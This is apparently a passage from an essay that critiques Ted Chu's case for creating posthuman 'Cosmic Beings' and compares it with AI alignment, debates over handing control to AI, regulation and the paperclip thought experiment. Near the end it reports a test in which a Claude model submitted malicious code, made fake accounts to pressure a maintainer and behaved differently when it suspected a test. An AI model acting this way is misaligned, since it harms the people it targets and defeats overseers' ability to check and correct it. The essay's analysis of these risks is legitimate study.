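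Another objection, made in the essay *Why I am not a successionist*, is based on a preference for one's own kind. Its author would not let family members die so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them. Chu says he does not want to leave human beings behind, but this answers the objection only for successors who develop out of existing people.

### Whether a duty survives Chu's caveats

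Chu is more careful than some of his language suggests. He accepts that humanity may try to create Cosmic Beings and fail, and he refuses to call them a destiny. According to Zimmerman, Chu also concedes that transhumanists may be wrong to think that Cosmic Beings are consistent with cosmic evolution and contribute to it.

The chance of failure does not remove a duty to try. Doctors, for example, have to treat patients they may not save. But the chance of failure does limit how much anyone should sacrifice for the attempt.

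The possibility that people have misread evolution is more damaging to Chu's case. By his own standard, a successor that wiped out other life and then stopped developing would be a disaster. If people cannot tell whether the project would serve evolution or harm it, a duty to serve evolution does not give them a firm duty to carry out the project. They could still have a weaker duty, which a secular humanist could accept, to keep life and mind going, for example by guarding against meteors, and to learn more before doing anything irreversible.

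Chu's refusal to speak of destiny is compatible with a duty, since people can only have duties where they have a choice, but it is harder to reconcile with the faith. Prisco, a sympathetic reader, describes the Cosmic View as contemplation of "our transcendent destiny", which suggests how easily readers can bring the idea back. Chu also wants zealots who persist through repeated setbacks, and people who keep in mind that they may have misread evolution are unlikely to remain zealots for long.

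## How Chu's view differs from aligning AI with human interests

Most companies that build advanced AI say they want to align it with human interests. Chu has a different goal, so he disagrees with them about whose values count, who sets the direction, what happens to humans and how much risk is acceptable.

### Whose values count

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 revision, which OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), starts from faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of that. They do so within firm limits OpenAI sets and under human oversight.

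A machine that met this standard perfectly would fail Chu's, because it would take its aims from people instead of having its own, as a Cosmic Being does. If a model helped a billion people live comfortably, Chu would consider that good but secondary.

Some advocates of alignment care about minds other than human ones, so a successionist could not fairly accuse all of them of merely favouring one species. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI will very probably kill everyone if companies build it on the current path. But in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, they write that they care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds that run on transistors and have values nothing like human ones. They also think humanity should build superintelligence someday. They and Chu could agree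 that an artificial mind can matter in its own right, but they would disagree about whether to create a powerful one before anyone knows what it will want.

### Who steers

In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Chu's project eventually requires humans to surrender that control. Prisco's review for IEET describes artificial minds taking over cosmic evolution from humans.

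The two views may be closer in practice than these statements suggest. Late in 2026, people in the industry were debating "handover", or giving AI lasting control over humanity's future. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not want handover but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and thought it much better than everyone dying. The blogger Scott Alexander is more positive. In Teslo's reading, he would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned.

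Supporters of handover reach a conclusion close to Chu's, but for a different reason. They expect the AI to look after the people who remain, so they need alignment to succeed first. Chu does not require a successor to have goodwill towards humans.

Many prominent people in AI reject handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, lists the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Boaz Barak among them, along with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who disputed an Axios report linking him to the idea. Barak wants people to keep control by using aligned AIs to monitor misaligned ones and stay ahead of them. This would require capping the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to do that. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies have no real alternative to handover. He knows of only one alternative that is not at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligent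 AI. If he is right, a company that sincerely intends to keep control could still lose it and end up with autonomous successors it never meant to create.

### What becomes of humans

In July 2014 Chu told Junges and Gallas that many people expect a higher intelligence to make humans unnecessary, or even to eliminate them mercilessly, as in science fiction. He found this fear understandable and answered it by saying that the posthuman future would advance human beings, not leave them behind. He did not explain what would keep a more powerful species from harming humans.

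Three months earlier, 33rd Square had reported that he said people must eventually create "a new species to succeed us". In the passage of his book that the publisher chose for *About the Book*, Chu writes more bluntly that "the human era as we have known it is coming to an end". These statements are compatible if he means that humanity's line of development will continue in another form, but harder to reconcile if "human beings" means everyone, including people who decline enhancement.

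Torres distinguishes creating or becoming a posthuman species from replacing humanity with it, two steps that discussions of posthumanity often treat as one. People who accept only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view. Chu's reassurance puts him in this group, and Prisco also understood him to mean that humanity would not be discarded. Torres considers coexistence implausible because unaltered humans would be useless to the posthumans running the world and would take up resources the posthumans wanted.

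Chu's forecast that superintelligent beings will use most or all of the Sun's output lends this worry some support. Earth receives less than a billionth of that output, so they could leave Earth its share and lose almost nothing. If they took everything, life on Earth would freeze. Human survival would therefore depend on whether they cared enough to leave that share, and Chu's definition of a Cosmic Being doesn't require them to care.

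Chu clearly wants Cosmic Beings to succeed humanity, but a full successionist would accept this even if it meant human extinction. Chu predicts that everyone will benefit, but he does not make human survival a condition. He ranks cosmic evolution above human happiness, which suggests he would choose cosmic evolution if he could have only one, though he has not said so in any known statement. It is fairest to call him a successionist in the sense that he wants Cosmic Beings to lead, with no declared position on human extinction.

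### Other answers to the succession question

Ginevra Lily Davis's recent essay "The Silicon Man" goes further. It proposes that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and treats human extinction as part of a cosmic vocation. Teslo, who discusses the essay, does not think this view is common, even in San Francisco.

Dan Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and a podcast, is more selective. He hopes for a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would prefer it to determine the future. It should be conscious, which Chu's definition does not require, and it should keep developing new powers and forms, which is close to Chu's will to evolve. In a conversation with Robert Wright for Nonzero (January 2026), Faggella also discussed kinds of succession to avoid.

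Faggella has put the question to many guests on The Trajectory. In the *Robin Hanson* episode, the economist says a successor must be adaptive, which is also one of Chu's conditions. The cosmologist Martin Rees thinks humans should step aside if the successors are conscious. Joe Carlsmith, who works on alignment, thinks the successor should instead be a wiser civilization, in which AI helps people think more clearly and does not replace them.

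Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the training of machines by reward, thinks succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued as follows:

1. Humanity has no unified government or shared view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings gain resources and power.

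Sutton's argument is about what will happen. Even if every step were true, it would not show that the outcome is good. Chu refuses to speak of destiny and needs people to choose succession. But he welcomes the political division that Sutton's first step describes.

### Variety and regulation

Prisco quotes Chu calling it "a blessing that no centralized 'world government' is on the horizon". Chu thinks people should despair if a global authority took away their freedom to experiment with different kinds of society. He holds this view because he believes in variation and selection, which is also why he welcomes zealots and cranks. He prefers a messy balance to central control, though he does not want unlimited fragmentation or laissez-faire.

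Chu finds the true spirit of evolution in Mao's slogan about letting a hundred flowers bloom, but the slogan's history counts against it. Mao's government invited criticism in 1956, then turned on the critics in 1957 and punished hundreds of thousands of people. Variety lasted only as long as the strongest party tolerated it. In a world with Cosmic Beings, the strongest party would be far stronger than any human government.

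Recent proposals for frontier AI, the most capable models, would limit experiments in advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from Transformer, describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Such rules would let officials stop an experiment before anyone has seen its result, which Chu's politics of variety is meant to prevent.

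In economics, by contrast, Chu sees a need for rules. He told Junges and Gallas that selfish motives run deeper than moral instincts, and that the pursuit of profit can do more public harm than good, especially to public goods such as clean air, unless strictly enforced rules protect the most vulnerable. But he said too many rules would kill creative initiative, so a society has to keep weighing the trade-offs. He still thought regulated capitalism had done better than any other system people had tried.

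Protection from a dangerous AI is a public good like clean air, since people benefit from it whether or not they pay. Chu's own reasoning therefore gives him grounds to accept some licensing. A rule that stopped one company from ending everyone else's experiments would even protect variety. Such a rule would not require a world government. Zimmerman reports that Chu wanted high-level conversations between Chinese and Americans, because their countries may be crucial to creating Cosmic Beings. If the two governments can discuss building them, they can discuss limits as well.

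### Consent and precaution

Zimmerman expects some readers to object that the project could change billions of lives without those people's informed consent, perhaps for the worse, at least for a time. Others will cite the precautionary principle and want to forbid the project until its supporters have dealt with the possible bad outcomes. Chu replies that if people had followed this principle for the past 150 years, many of the most beneficial technologies would never have appeared.

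Chu is probably right about the past, since a demand for proof of safety might well have stopped aviation. But people survived the failures of earlier technologies and could correct them. Governments banned leaded petrol when it turned out to poison people, but they could not ban a successor that was more capable than they were and did not want to stop. The historical record is also a biased sample, because nobody would be here to consult it if a past invention had destroyed humanity.

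Chu's preference for many experiments makes the difficulty worse. Repeated trials are a good way to learn when each failure is small, but when one failure can end the process, every further trial adds to the danger. If, for illustration, each attempt to create a Cosmic Being carried a 1% chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through 100 independent attempts safely would be about 37% (0.99^100).

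Chu could answer that delay is risky too, since a meteor might end self-conscious life before it spreads. But in *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet in the next century at about one in a million. On that estimate, taking a few more decades for extra care would add very little risk of this kind.

Some opponents do not rely on the precautionary principle. Yudkowsky and Soares reject it outright and describe themselves as fans of most technology. They oppose building superintelligence on the current path because they think disaster is likely, and the benefits of past inventions do not count against that estimate. To answer them, Chu would have to show that disaster is less likely than they think.

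His reply also does not address consent. Earlier inventors did not ask the whole world for permission, but they were not proposing to give up humanity's leading position. Chu calls for everyone to take part in the adventure, but this would amount to consent only if people were free to refuse and their refusal could affect what happened. AI companies face the same objection if their plans end in handover. Teslo asks what part the consent of most of humanity would play, and what democracy would then mean.

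### A capable successor with worthless aims

The hardest case for Chu is a being with the abilities he wants but goals that nobody would admire. An example that Nick Bostrom made famous is an AI whose only goal is to turn matter into paperclips. Such an AI could be far more intelligent than any human, redesign itself for each new environment and spread through the galaxy, destroying whatever life it meets.

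This AI is autonomous and adapts without help. It keeps improving itself so that it can make more paperclips, and it spreads intelligence to places it had never reached. Chu could still exclude it by insisting that a Cosmic Being must value evolution for its own sake, which is a reasonable reading of his phrase "a will to continuously evolve". But a second AI that valued its own evolution above everything else could meet the whole definition, even if it felt nothing and exterminated every creature that does feel.

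Chu's wider outlook gives him some reason to object to the second AI. He wants to fill the universe with life and intelligence, so its extermination of living things would count against it. His love of variety counts against a galaxy full of identical machines. Yet thousands of competing kinds of unconscious machine would be varied, intelligent and perhaps alive in some broad sense. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a technologically magnificent world with nobody there to enjoy it as a Disneyland without children. To rule out such a world, Chu would have to require that our successors be conscious, as Faggella does, and probably that their lives be good for them.

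Selection would not enforce these requirements, because the paperclip maker survives and multiplies well. People would have to discard it, and by the time they recognized the problem it might be too powerful to discard. They would do better to shape an AI's aims beforehand and check that they had succeeded. Alignment researchers are trying to do the same thing, but to give AI different aims. So a successionist who cares what the successor is like needs much of the same technical work, even though they reject the goal of serving humans.

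A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute suggests how difficult the checking could be. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The model had internet access, and its safeguards against cyberattacks were off. The Institute says no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

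The Institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The result reveals little about the model's ultimate aims, if it has any, but it means that a successionist could not establish what a candidate successor valued just by asking it. Newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were in a test, so their better behaviour might not carry over to situations they believed were real.

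As far as is known, Chu has not said publicly how people should check a Cosmic Being's aims, and later records of his work do not clarify his view. In September 2014 he became chief economist of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for private investment. His article on the World Economic Forum's *Ted Chu* page is about global economic growth. A later biography, the Millennium Institute's *Ted Chu*, mentions his continuing interest in how human development can serve as the frontier of cosmic evolution, but not AI safety. His view can't be inferred from his transhumanism either, because transhumanists disagree about AI. According to *Transhumanism and AI: Toward Prosperity or Extinction*, some see no reason to worry about it, while others want to halt its development immediately.
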